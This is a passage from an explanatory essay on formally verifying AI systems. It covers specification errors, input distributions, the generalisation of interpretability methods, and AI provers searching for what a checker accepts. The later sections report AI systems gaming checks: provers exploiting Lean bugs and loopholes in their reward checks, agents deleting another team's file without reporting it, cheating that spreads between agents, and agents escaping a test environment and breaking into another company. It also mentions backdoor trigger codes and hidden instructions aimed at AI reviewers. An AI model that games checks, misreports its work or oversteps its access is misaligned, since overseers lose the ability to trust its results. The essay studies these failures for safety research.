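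People may also know what they want to check but be unable to express it directly in the tool. *What TLA+ can and can't check* (Wayne, 2026) makes this point about TLA+, a language for describing the designs of systems with many parts running at once. TLA+ treats a system as a set of possible runs, each a sequence of states, and its operators describe what is always or eventually true in a single run. But "the assistant gives the same medical advice whatever political views the user mentions" compares two runs, so checking it requires modeling two copies of the assistant side by side.

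### Testing the specification

Feng and Sergey test specifications much as programmers test programs. They take an example input with its right answer and check that the precondition allows the input, that the postcondition accepts the right answer, and that the postcondition rejects every other answer. A program then searches for a counterexample, which is far easier than proving that none exists.

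Suppose a specification for sorting requires the output to be in ascending order and to contain every element of the input as often as the input does, but doesn't forbid extra elements. If the input is an empty list, the output should also be empty, but the specification would accept a list containing only 0.

Random answers rarely reveal a fault, since hardly any random text begins and ends with "db". The program therefore makes small changes to the right answer, such as adding one to a number or inserting an element, which is how it found "db/db".

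Feng and Sergey tested 188 specifications from Verina and 104 from CLEVER. They found 13 weak ones in Verina and 18 in CLEVER, about one in ten overall, though the tests can't show how many they missed. The teams behind both benchmarks acknowledged the errors, and the Verina team had corrected nearly all of its own by the time the results appeared. The same tests exposed a faulty reference program in CLEVER. It was meant to compute the running maximum of a list, but it started from 0 and so gave wrong results when the first number was negative.

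The third check assumes that each input has only one right answer. That suits a network that labels digits but not a language model, because most questions have many acceptable answers. Feng and Sergey suggest replacing it with a looser rule, such as requiring any two accepted answers to be equivalent under a definition the user supplies. That definition would then have to be correct. Their method also doesn't detect specifications that merely restate a particular algorithm.

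An alternative is to prove, using only the specification, that a given input must produce the expected output. If the specification also allows other outputs, the proof fails. Feng and Sergey report that this works very well in Dafny but is resource-intensive in Lean, where the resources set aside for dozens of such tests are enough for only three or four. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about resource use. It describes LeetProof, a system in which a language model drafts a specification with about ten test cases, Lean checks that the draft is well formed, and another model reviews it for common mistakes. The last step is random testing, to catch what the reviewer missed.

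Another check looks for parts of the program that the proof never uses. Tomb and Joshi, in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, count part of a program as uncovered if verification would still succeed with anything at all in its place. Their method can reveal vacuous proofs and code that the specification doesn't constrain, with what they consider a reasonable increase in running time. The same idea could help with neural networks, because a proof about a network that never uses the network's weights almost certainly proves the wrong theorem. In the odd-or-even example, the faulty score gave full marks for any permitted label, so the proof would have succeeded whatever the weights were.

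Someone could also have a language model translate the formal statement back into plain language, without showing it the original request, and then compare the translation with the request. This should work well for finding a missing condition, which would also be missing from the translation, but less well for finding a definition with an unexpected meaning. For example, an accurate translation of the binary specification would include "subtract the code for 0 from the code for each character", which sounds right to anyone who has forgotten how subtraction works in Lean.

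A stricter test is to have several people or AI systems formalise the same request independently, then prove that their versions are equivalent. CLEVER grades AI-written specifications this way, against a hidden reference version. In a study summarised by ScienceToStartup (2026), Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems, but only 81.3% also passed CLEVER's test. A specification can fail because it differs from the reference or because Claude couldn't prove the two equivalent. Still, AI systems have become much better at writing specifications. In 2025 the best model on Verina, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote specifications that were neither too strong nor too weak only 51% of the time.

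Two equivalent specifications can both be wrong. If both authors forget that Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at 0, their specifications can match and contain the same error. Two AI models that learned from the same text are especially likely to make the same mistake.

### Reading the statement instead of the proof

Many people are optimistic about formal methods because statements are usually much shorter than their proofs. Miranda (2026) argues in *Asking the Right Question* that a person overseeing AI-written arguments doesn't have to follow every step if a checker does so and the person understands the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The statement fits on one line, but the original proof ran to 129 pages. Anthropic's *Formalizing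 Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude's formal version has 13 million lines and proves 29,500 intermediate theorems. To know what Claude proved, a reader only has to check the one-line statement and the few definitions it uses.

In *Updates*, a Lean user known as gasstationmanager (2026) describes a project template with a folder that contains only theorem statements. People review that folder, and tools such as Comparator check that the proofs elsewhere in the project establish exactly those statements.

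Fermat's theorem takes only a short line to state in Lean because it uses whole numbers, addition and powers, which mathematicians defined long ago and Lean's users have relied on in thousands of other theorems. A new system needs new definitions. In the proof-carrying system that Appel and colleagues built, the safety property was only a small part of the specification. A theorem about a neural network's accuracy needs definitions of the network's arithmetic, the score and the input distribution. Nobody has to read the network's weights if they can confirm that the weights came from the deployed model, but someone has to read the rest of the specification, including these definitions.

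This reading takes longer than the optimists' argument suggests. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that writing the definitions and theorem statements was harder than writing the proofs. People had to compare every line with the original paper. Claude's definitions worked but were hard to read, and the team spent most of its time revising them until a reviewer could follow them. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, also say that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications, though they write for a company that sells verification.

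Careful reading doesn't catch everything either. Verina and CLEVER contain short specifications that had been vetted as reference examples for other people to use, but about one in ten was still too weak. That error rate is much lower than it would be if nobody had read them, but it is high for a guarantee about a dangerous system.

Miranda accepts that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof, and that deciding what to ask may be the one job people can't hand over, but thinks that most of what people care about, even love, can in principle have a mathematical form. Galois expects the opposite for most systems. It predicts that easily produced AI-written proofs will let people quickly verify every compiler and operating system kernel, and that people will then get stuck, because "Even Claude can't tell us what to want."

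## The inputs a guarantee covers

A specification also has to state which inputs the claim covers. The odd-or-even network had a valid proof of 90% accuracy, but it was right only half the time when half of its inputs were the number 9.

### Averages and regions

An average guarantee, the kind Gross and colleagues use, has the form E[f(l, M(x))] ≥ b, where x is drawn from an input distribution D. A region guarantee has the form f(l, M(x)) ≥ b for every x in a region R, so the bound holds for each input separately. Network verifiers normally prove region guarantees, such as a bound that holds for every image in a small box of pixel values.

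An average guarantee limits the expected error rate, provided that inputs follow the distribution D. The cubic proof for the Max-of-K networks establishes an accuracy of at least 0.953 when all sequences are equally likely, so someone who enters a thousand random lists should expect at most about 47 wrong answers. But the bound alone doesn't establish whether the answer for any particular list is right.

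A region guarantee holds for every input in a region R, no matter how rare the input is or who chose it. Even an attacker with the network's weights and unlimited time can't find a counterexample inside R, because none exists. But the guarantee doesn't cover any input outside R, not even an image just beyond its edge.

Published results often combine the two forms. For example, Murray's certifier certified 95.65% of a set of test images of handwritten digits. Each certificate is a region guarantee, because the label stays the same for every image within the radius. The 95.65% is an average over one collection of digits and could be much lower for digits written by young children.

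### When users' inputs differ from the assumed ones

The cubic proof certifies 95.31% of the 16,777,216 possible sequences, averaged over the 151 networks. A network could be wrong on all of the other 4.69%, about 787,000 sequences, without contradicting the proof. Running every input shows that the networks get only about 13,000 wrong on average, but nobody could do this for a larger task.

If users favour some sequences over others, the uncertified ones may come up more than 4.69% of the time. Let p(x) be the probability that D gives to sequence x, and let q(x) be the probability that a user enters it. Suppose that no sequence is more than c times as likely in use as D assumes, so that q(x) ≤ c × p(x) for every x. The error rate in use is the total of q(x) over the sequences that the network gets wrong. Adding up the inequality over those sequences gives

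error rate in use ≤ c × (error rate under D) ≤ c × (1 − b).

With b at 0.9531 and c at 2, at most 9.4% of answers are wrong. With c at 5, the limit is about 23%. Once c is above about 21, the limit exceeds 100% and the proof guarantees nothing, because users might enter only uncertified sequences.

Ordinary habits can push c that high. Suppose people always sort their four numbers before entering them, and every sorted list is equally likely. There are 766,480 sorted lists, so each is about 22 times as likely as it is under D. The proof leaves 787,000 sequences uncertified, which is more than the number of sorted lists, so every sorted list could get a wrong answer without contradicting the figure of 0.953.

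Small numbers are a more realistic problem, since the networks copy numbers below about 7 unreliably. An app that reports the most goals a team scored in its last four football matches would receive almost entirely numbers in this range. Since only 2,401 lists consist entirely of numbers from 0 to 6, a network could fail on all of them and lose about 0.014 percentage points of accuracy under a uniform D.

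### Separate bounds for separate groups

Gross and colleagues point out in an appendix that their proofs don't depend on D being uniform. One part of the program C bounds the network's performance on a limited group of inputs, and another part combines the bounds for all the groups into one figure. A different distribution only requires changing the weight of each group in the second part.

As an invented example of how much this can help, suppose a proof gives a lower bound of 0.98 for lists whose largest number is 32 or more, and 0.55 for the rest. Under a uniform D, the rest make up one list in sixteen, so the overall bound is 15/16 × 0.98 + 1/16 × 0.55, or about 0.953. If half of the lists people enter have no number above 31, reweighting gives 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.55, or 0.765. The rule with c would guarantee only about 0.625, because those lists are eight times as likely as under D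 and the rule multiplies the whole shortfall of 0.047 by eight.

This calculation still assumes that users choose evenly within each group. If 0.55 is an average over the smaller lists, a user's favourite lists might all be among the 45% that the network may get wrong. The Max-of-K proofs avoid this problem because C certifies particular combinations of numbers, and the network gets every sequence that such a combination covers right. The average bound is therefore built out of region guarantees, and for any distribution at all,

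error rate in use ≤ share of users' inputs that the proof did not certify.

This is why Gross and colleagues can write that their method bounds performance on any distribution over valid sequences. But someone who enters only uncertified sequences gets a bound of 0%, even though the networks answer most of those correctly. Gross and colleagues also warn that a distribution far from uniform may give a poor bound, because the proof may use too little computation on the inputs that matter most. People who know which inputs are common can fix this by checking those inputs more thoroughly. For the football app, C could run all 2,401 lists.

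If users' habits are unknown, Gross and colleagues suggest choosing a very broad D that covers every distribution the users' inputs might follow. But a broad D gives each input a tiny probability, so c becomes enormous for any particular pattern of use. Any useful guarantee then has to come from the separate bounds.

### Inputs known only from samples

The Max-of-K task has a short, exact list of valid inputs. Gross and colleagues note that a proof can cover even an infinite set of inputs, as long as a computer can calculate their probabilities and the set meets a technical condition. This is difficult for a language model because nobody can write down the probabilities of its inputs.

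A guarantee over a uniform D would be useless. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. A model could be right on 99.99% of these texts and wrong on every sentence anyone has ever written. A researcher at ARC describes the distribution that matters as "plausible inputs for GPT-6". That distribution has no formula, and people know it only through examples, such as logs of what users have typed.

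ARC's estimators need a description of D, so the researcher proposes to start from a general assumption about its shape and use samples to fill in the details. In the simplest case, each input is a single number from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean. Suppose the model squares its input and the true mean is 1, which makes the model's average output 2. Averaging the model's outputs on 100 samples gives an expected squared error of 0.06. Estimating the mean from the same samples, squaring it and adding the variance reduces the error to about 0.04, because this method uses the known variance and plain averaging does not.

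The assumed shape of the input distribution matters most for rare inputs. Suppose the model fails whenever its input is above 5, and a thousand samples look like a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Under the fitted distribution, the chance of failure is about one in 3.5 million. But if one user in 10,000 belongs to a group whose inputs centre on 5, the true chance is about one in 20,000, around 170 times higher. There is a 90% chance that the thousand samples include nobody from that group.

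A larger sample helps only in proportion to its size. If a million randomly chosen prompts contain no requests of a certain kind, one can be 95% confident that such requests make up less than about three in a million. A service that receives a billion prompts a day could still get about 3,000 of them daily.

For real text, the assumed distribution would have to be far richer than a normal one. The researcher mentions the output of a generative model with unknown parameters as one option. Someone would then have to fit a second network to represent the users, and any guarantee about the first network would depend on how well the second imitates them, including in situations that the samples barely cover.

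### Whether nature can be trusted

This use of samples seems to conflict with ARC's rule that an estimator must not assume unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. The researcher answers that training may have optimised the model's weights to fool people, but nothing has optimised how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice, which can only be found by measuring. The model's internals therefore need careful examination, while sampling is safe for studying the inputs. The researcher makes an exception for data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading examples in the data.

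This is a good argument for much of what people ask. People don't choose their homework questions because the model will get them wrong, so last month's questions are a fair guide to next month's. The argument is weaker for people who want the model to fail, because they try different wordings and keep whatever works. A sample of past attacks also leaves out those that haven't been invented yet.

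A small calculation shows when this matters. Suppose the error rate for ordinary users is at most e, and a share a of all requests comes from attackers who always succeed. Then

error rate in use ≤ (1 − a) × e + a.

For the Max-of-K networks, with e at 4.69% and a at 1%, the limit rises only to about 5.6%. The increase could matter much more for a catastrophic failure. If e is one in a billion and one request in a million comes from a successful attacker, the limit is about one in a million, a thousand times higher than for ordinary users. Almost all of the risk then comes from inputs that a sample of ordinary users would never contain.

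Even a perfect understanding of the model doesn't solve this. For the network that behaves well unless its input contains a secret code, an ideal explanation might describe the code exactly. But if people fit D to ordinary conversations, the chance that anyone types the code is practically zero, and so is the estimated chance of a catastrophe. The estimate is correct for D but misleading about someone who knows the code. To account for that person, we need to know whether any input leads to a catastrophe, which takes a region guarantee or a D that deliberately includes attackers.

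Models also influence the inputs they receive. In a long conversation, much of the input at each step is text the model wrote earlier. An agent that edits files and later reads them has partly created its own inputs. Even users with no hostile intent give a model harder tasks once it handles the easy ones. In all of these cases, D depends on the model's trained weights, so the inputs no longer come from a source independent of the model.

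One remedy is to treat the whole conversation as part of M, so that D only has to describe the first message and any later input from the outside world. But that later input includes the user's replies, which depend on what the model wrote. Describing them would require a simulation of how people respond to answers that no earlier model has given them. ARC's argument therefore covers only inputs that don't depend on the model's output. The researcher thinks that handling real-world data has recently gone from a problem ARC didn't know how to approach to a set of well-defined technical questions.

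### Regions around a sentence

A region guarantee doesn't require estimating D, but someone still has to choose the region. For images, a small box of pixel values is easy to define but doesn't match what people mean by "the same picture". Moving a handwritten digit one pixel to the side turns some pixels from black to white, which puts the image far outside the region, although a reader would still see the same digit.

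Text is harder because a word can't be changed by a small amount like 0.01. Ladner and Althoff build their region in the space of embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent tokens. For each token, they collect its synonyms and take the convex hull of their embeddings, which is the set of all weighted averages of those points. The hull of two synonyms is the line between them, and the hull of three is a triangle. The region for a sentence contains every combination of one point from each token's hull.

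Hulls remove the need to check each version of a sentence separately. If ten words in a sentence each have five possible forms, the sentence has about 9.8 million versions, too many to check one at a time for every sentence and layer. Ten hulls, one per word, together contain all of these versions.

The region between real inputs also contains many points that aren't text. For example, the point halfway between the embeddings of "buy" and "purchase" is not the embedding of any word. The verifier needs boxes, which contain far more of these points. A box around three points in GPT-2's signals extends in up to 768 directions, while the triangle between the points extends in only two. A guarantee for the whole box still covers the real sentences, but the extra points can make its bound loose.

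Replacing words with synonyms from a thesaurus can also add sentences that mean something else. If the replacement ignores which sense of "fire" is intended, it could turn "fire the gun" into "sack the gun". The guarantee would then require a model to treat the two sentences alike, even though treating them differently wouldn't be a mistake.

The region also excludes many rephrasings. The hulls give each position in the sentence its own set of points, so the number of tokens is fixed. A paraphrase that adds "please", splits a sentence in two or switches to French isn't in the region. A misspelling is excluded too, unless someone listed it. Ladner and Althoff's region for full rephrasings allows such changes, but it depends on which rewrites a language model generated.

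Enlarging the region to include more rephrasings adds more meaningless points and weakens the bound. An attacker who can read the definition of the region can also choose an input outside it. So a region guarantee is strongest where people can list the valid inputs exactly, as in the Max-of-K task, and weakest where they have to use a geometric region to approximate the set of inputs that share a meaning.

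### Circuits on unfamiliar inputs

Mechanistic explanations depend on inputs in the same way, because researchers nearly always find and test them on a chosen set of examples. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tests whether a circuit found on one version of a task also works on another. The study used four simple tasks and three models, GPT-2 and two larger ones with 7 and 8 billion weights. For each version, the researchers found a circuit from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others.

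Faithfulness is based on how far the right answer's output score leads a wrong answer's. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone gives the same lead as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than a model with every component disabled. A circuit counted as failing to transfer only if it fell short of the other version's own circuit by more than chance variation would explain.

| Task | Pairs of versions | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
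|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming who receives a gift in a sentence | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Adding two numbers | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In the box task, a prompt lists objects and their boxes and then asks what one box contains. Rai and colleagues used prompts that ask about the first object in the list to find a circuit in one of the larger models. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.93 on such prompts but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. Most people would consider these the same task, and they could not predict the drop from the 0.93 score alone.

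The totals mostly reflect the box task, which supplies 101 of the 136 pairs. Sequence continuation transferred every time, so a circuit doesn't always depend on the examples used to find it. But the researchers couldn't have known in advance which tasks would transfer.

Testing on a wider mixture of inputs doesn't necessarily help. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition and box prompts in equal parts, the resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit found from addition prompts alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found from box prompts alone scored 0.12 on addition. Almost all of the mixed circuit's connections were in at least one of the separate circuits. The method had combined two mechanisms into one circuit, which was not apparent from the high scores. Rai and colleagues suggest first grouping the examples by which connections matter for each, then finding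 a circuit for every group, although they treat the groups as hypotheses.

People who choose between circuits by their faithfulness scores can also pick the wrong one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms? (2026)* compares automatically discovered circuits of equal size. In one set of comparisons where the scores ranked two circuits in the wrong order, choosing the higher-ranked circuit lowered performance on new inputs by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

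The certified circuits of Anani and colleagues, whose components stay the same when a few of the examples change, seem to be evidence of the opposite. The researchers found circuits for 100 kinds of object using ordinary ImageNet photographs, then tested them on four collections of corrupted or unusual images. The table gives accuracy at the best circuit size for each collection.

| Images | Whole network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
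|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, used to find the circuits | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| ImageNet-O | 81% | 93% | 98% |

Ordinary circuits lost accuracy on three of the four new collections, while certified circuits stayed above 90% on every collection. Anani and colleagues argue that unstable components often respond to misleading cues, such as the wrist in a picture of a watch, and that leaving them out helps circuits generalise.

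These figures are weaker evidence about explanations than they look. Each circuit was scored only on images of its own object, so a circuit that classified every image as a crocodile would score 100% on crocodiles. On ImageNet-A, the whole network classified only 7% of images correctly, compared with 94% for the certified circuits. A circuit that correctly classifies images the network gets wrong may be a good crocodile detector, but it doesn't explain what the network does with those images.

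### Replacement networks on unfamiliar inputs

Sparse autoencoders show a similar dependence on data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful? (2025)* reports that probes, here simple classifiers that use an autoencoder's features, did much worse when the test data differed from the training data. One possible reason was that the probes relied on features with no real connection to the question. Removing the features whose written labels looked irrelevant recovered only a little of the drop, so reading the labels would not have revealed the main problem. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize? (2025)* describes features that indicate whether a question is answerable. Features that worked well on the original data gave widely varying results on other datasets, though a few transferred well.

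In vision models the result can go the other way. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that classifiers using autoencoder features did better on unfamiliar images than classifiers using the model's original signals. That is evidence that the features are useful for classification, but it doesn't test whether the autoencoder still matches the model.

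Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, give a geometric reason why the match gets worse. A model's internal signals vary mostly along a limited number of directions. A replacement network learns to reproduce those directions from its training data, but the important directions change on different text.

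Suppose signals on the training data all point east, and the replacement can produce only eastward signals. If new text turns the signals 30 degrees towards the north, the replacement can reproduce the eastward part but not the northward part. It loses sin²(30°), or 25%, of the signals' squared length. Lim and colleagues prove more generally that the avoidable loss lies between two fixed multiples of the squared distance between the old and new sets of directions.

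One study tested replacement networks for two small language models, GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, on newer web pages, company financial filings and prompts designed to provoke false answers. Its repair method takes about 2,000 internal signals from the new kind of text, rotates the replacement's output directions to match and then refits them. This took half a second for GPT-2. On the prompts designed to provoke false answers, substituting GPT-2's original transcoder changed the model's prediction error by 0.047, and the repair reduced that change to 0.001. On the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the repair reduced the corresponding change for an autoencoder only from 0.065 to 0.060.

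Lim and colleagues' theorem covers the loss from missing directions, not faithfulness as a whole. Rotating the directions alone reduced the distance in the theorem to zero, but the score on a test of how much the top features affect the model's output fell from 0.74 to 0.44. Combining rotation with their other step raised the score to 0.96. Certifying explanations by this distance alone would therefore have meant accepting a worse one.

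The repair leaves each feature active on the same inputs as before but changes what the feature contributes to the output. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that a feature's meaning may change as a result, so an auditor would have to recheck the old labels. The repair also requires samples of the new text, which people can collect for financial filings but not for an attack that nobody has tried yet.

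## AI systems that search for what the checker accepts

An AI system that writes explanations could try certificates until the checker accepts one, much as people who want a model to fail try inputs until one makes it fail. Honest authors seldom trigger a bug in the checker, because it rejects nearly all wrong proofs. But a search keeps any certificate that passes, including a wrong one accepted because of a bug.

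Rute (2025) opened a discussion among Lean users, *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, that includes a history of such exploits. When someone proposed automatic payments for Lean proofs in 2024, Mario Carneiro replied that Lean wasn't designed for this and that the money would encourage people to look for exploits. Rewarding an AI system for accepted proofs creates the same incentive.

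### How a search changes the odds

An invented example shows how much depends on the rate at which false claims get through. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 claims about a network. Half are true, and it proves 80% of the true ones. Let q be the chance that it gets the checker to accept a false one. Then

chance that an accepted claim is true = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × q) = 0.8 / (0.8 + q).

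If q, the chance that the checker accepts a false claim, is 1%, the checker accepts 400 true claims and 5 false ones, so about 99% of accepted claims are true. If q is 10%, it accepts 50 false ones, and the share falls to about 89%. If the false claims are honest mistakes, q might be one in a million, and the checker would probably accept none of the 500.

Repeated attempts raise q, the chance that a false claim is accepted. Suppose each new attempt at a false claim has a one in 1,000 chance of hitting a bug. The chance of success is about 9.5% after 100 attempts and about 63% after 1,000. Extra attempts also help the system prove true claims, but that gain stops once it has proved them all. With 1,000 attempts per claim, it might get all 500 true claims accepted along with 316 of the 500 false ones, so only 61% of accepted claims would be true.

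The share of claims that are true also matters. If only one claim in a hundred is true and q is 1%, the checker accepts about 8 true claims and 10 false ones for every 1,000 it checks. An ambitious claim, such as that a model never deceives anyone, may well belong to a group in which true claims are this rare.

### What a second checker adds

Now suppose q is 10% and a second checker examines everything the first one accepts. It passes all 400 valid proofs. How many of the 50 false claims does it also pass?

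| Share of the 50 false claims that also pass the second checker | False claims left | Chance that an accepted claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (unrelated errors, equally common) | 5 | 98.8% |
| 50% | 25 | 94.1% |
| 90% | 45 | 89.9% |
| 100% | 50 | 88.9% |

The second checker removes nine in ten false claims in the first row but none in the last, because there every certificate that gets a false claim past one checker also gets it past the other.

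A system that must pass both checkers discards any false certificate that only one of them accepts, so its results move towards the bottom of the table, where Kumar's Collatz disproof belongs. The first row is realistic for accidents, and it could also hold for a search if the system never learns what the second checker accepts.

### Theorem provers that exploited Lean

The clearest documented cases involve models trained by reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs. The model attempts many proofs, a program checks them, and training makes the kinds of attempt that passed more likely. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) describes two such models from the company DeepSeek, one with 7 billion weights and one with 671 billion. The smaller one solved 13 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, that the larger one had missed. The developers noticed that it often used an unusual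 technique for reasoning about the sizes of sets, and reported it under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning".

According to Rute's discussion, a Lean user soon noticed that some of the published proofs were invalid. One of Lean's commands could fail and leave a gap in the proof without the usual warning. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) counts at least three affected proofs. *Prover Agent* (2025), whose own experiments had to avoid the same bug, notes that DeepSeek corrected its results in a second version of its paper.

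The bug also lasted longer than people thought. The history, working from memory, says Lean 4.13 accidentally fixed it, but Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, still got invalid proofs accepted in version 4.15. They ran the smaller DeepSeek model on 659 Putnam problems and had Lean list the assumptions behind every accepted proof, which exposes the gap. They compared plain sampling, where the model just tries again, with a tree search that puts more effort into approaches that have already produced accepted proofs.

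| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems with an accepted proof | Problems left after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

With plain sampling, four times as many attempts produced five more accepted solutions but only one more that survived the audit. The invented example has the same pattern, except that these figures measure invalid proofs rather than false claims. A statement can be true even if its proof is invalid.

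Vamshi and Yang found no such proofs from two other provers, and none from the DeepSeek model on physics problems. They suggest the model didn't know enough physics in Lean to set up the exploit. Their audit would have missed exploits that leave no gap in the list of assumptions.

### What training against a flawed checker teaches

When a model is working on a statement that is false or too hard for it, honest attempts never earn a reward. If one attempt in a thousand passes because of a bug in the checker, then every reward on that statement comes from using the bug, and training makes the model more likely to use it again. The model gets the same reward for this as for a correct proof, so the reward can't be used to tell whether it is learning mathematics.

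Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*. Around the 80th step of reinforcement learning, the share of proofs that passed their check jumped. The check confirmed that Lean accepted the file and that the target theorem was unchanged, but the model could edit everything around the theorem and had learned to cheat there. The team wrote a stricter check that inspects the structure of the whole file, went back to step 80 and resumed training with the new check as the reward. They compared the two versions of the model on 1,024 training problems.

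| Check | Model trained on the flawed check | Model retrained on the stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the file | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| The theorem is also unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| The file also passes the stricter check | 27.9% | 48.7% |

About 70% of the first model's proofs that passed the flawed check failed the stricter one. That model also produced far fewer proofs that passed every check, so learning to cheat seems to have made it worse at learning to prove things.

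The 48.7% figure may be too high, because the check that produced it also determined the retrained model's rewards. If the model had found a way around the stricter check, the figure would include those proofs too. The team caught the original problem only because the pass rate jumped. A separate check that never influences training would be better for noticing a gradual change, but it would lose this advantage once developers used it as a reward.

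Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that provers trained this way "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward." Vamshi and Yang's results don't support so broad a claim, since two of their three provers showed no sign of the exploit. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using the strictest available checks during training. They also found about 400 Lean benchmark statements that are provably defective, some because their assumptions contradict each other. A model trained on these statements can earn rewards for noticing the mistake.

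A bigger worry is that a model could learn a general habit of cheating. The Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) mentions an August 2026 study by Anthropic, which found that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. No published experiment described here tests whether exploiting a proof checker has the same effect.

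### How often current models cheat

Most graders are much weaker than Lean, and general-purpose models do exploit them. The newest figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One test measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

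| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These percentages can't substitute for q. They count boundary crossings as well as cases where a system fooled a scorer, and fooling a simple scorer is far easier than getting a false claim past Lean's kernel.

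The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it examined in a set of cybersecurity tests cheated. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates over 475 runs per model, including 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's conclusion that cheating depends on training techniques as well as the model's ability. Gray Swan's results fit this, since some of the most capable models cheat least.

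AISI also asked the models about their behaviour afterwards. In less than half of cases, the models said that their cheating was wrong, and they sometimes seemed to think that the rules allowed it. Asking an AI system whether its certificate is honest is therefore a poor substitute for checking the certificate.

Cheating can also spread between agents, which matters if a large explanation needs many of them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% cheated. On the next problem, 70% of agents with an accepted cheat in their past cheated, compared with 32%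 of those that had started with an empty record.

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in AISI's tests, also helped Hulin find a bug in Lean's kernel in July 2026. So the same model had some of the skill needed to defeat a proof checker and some tendency to cheat. But Hulin was deliberately looking for bugs, and Kumar published the Collatz disproof knowing it was false. The proofs from DeepSeek's and Wang's models exploited the software around the kernel rather than the kernel.

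### A bet on whether experts would notice

In 2026 two specialists in formal methods made a public bet of $256, payable to the winner's chosen charity, on whether someone will publish a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator within a year. To count, the proof must draw attention from the Lean community, for example because it appears to settle an important question. At least two experienced Lean programmers must spend time on it, and it must take at least 48 hours for anyone to discover the flaw, which could be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the theorem statement. Both bettors think this outcome would mean a serious case of AI misalignment and an urgent need to strengthen Lean.

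The bettor who expects it to happen has about eight years of experience with formal methods but isn't a Lean expert. They argue that AI companies have a financial reason to want tasks whose answers a program can check, and that formal proof is the best such task. Reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat, and the bettor thinks it would be silly to expect Lean to be an exception. It may already have happened, since it isn't clear whether OpenAI found all the kernel bugs it reported by looking for them or found some when a model cheated in training.

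Whether such a proof would fool experts is less obvious, and the bettor's argument here draws on their work in cybersecurity. Security researchers have repeatedly found attacks that broke widely held assumptions, including assumptions about how computer chips behave. A harmless-looking proof step could have a side effect that nobody thought to check. Deliberately confusing code can be very hard for people to read, and hidden instructions can mislead AI reviewers. Models are also improving quickly, and this bettor thinks they are misaligned in subtle ways. Both bettors had in mind an incident, described by InternetUA, in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test.

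The bettor on the other side, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms for a living, agrees that more kernel bugs will appear, that AI systems will exploit them, and that some model will cheat. The two sides disagree about what happens once experts start looking.

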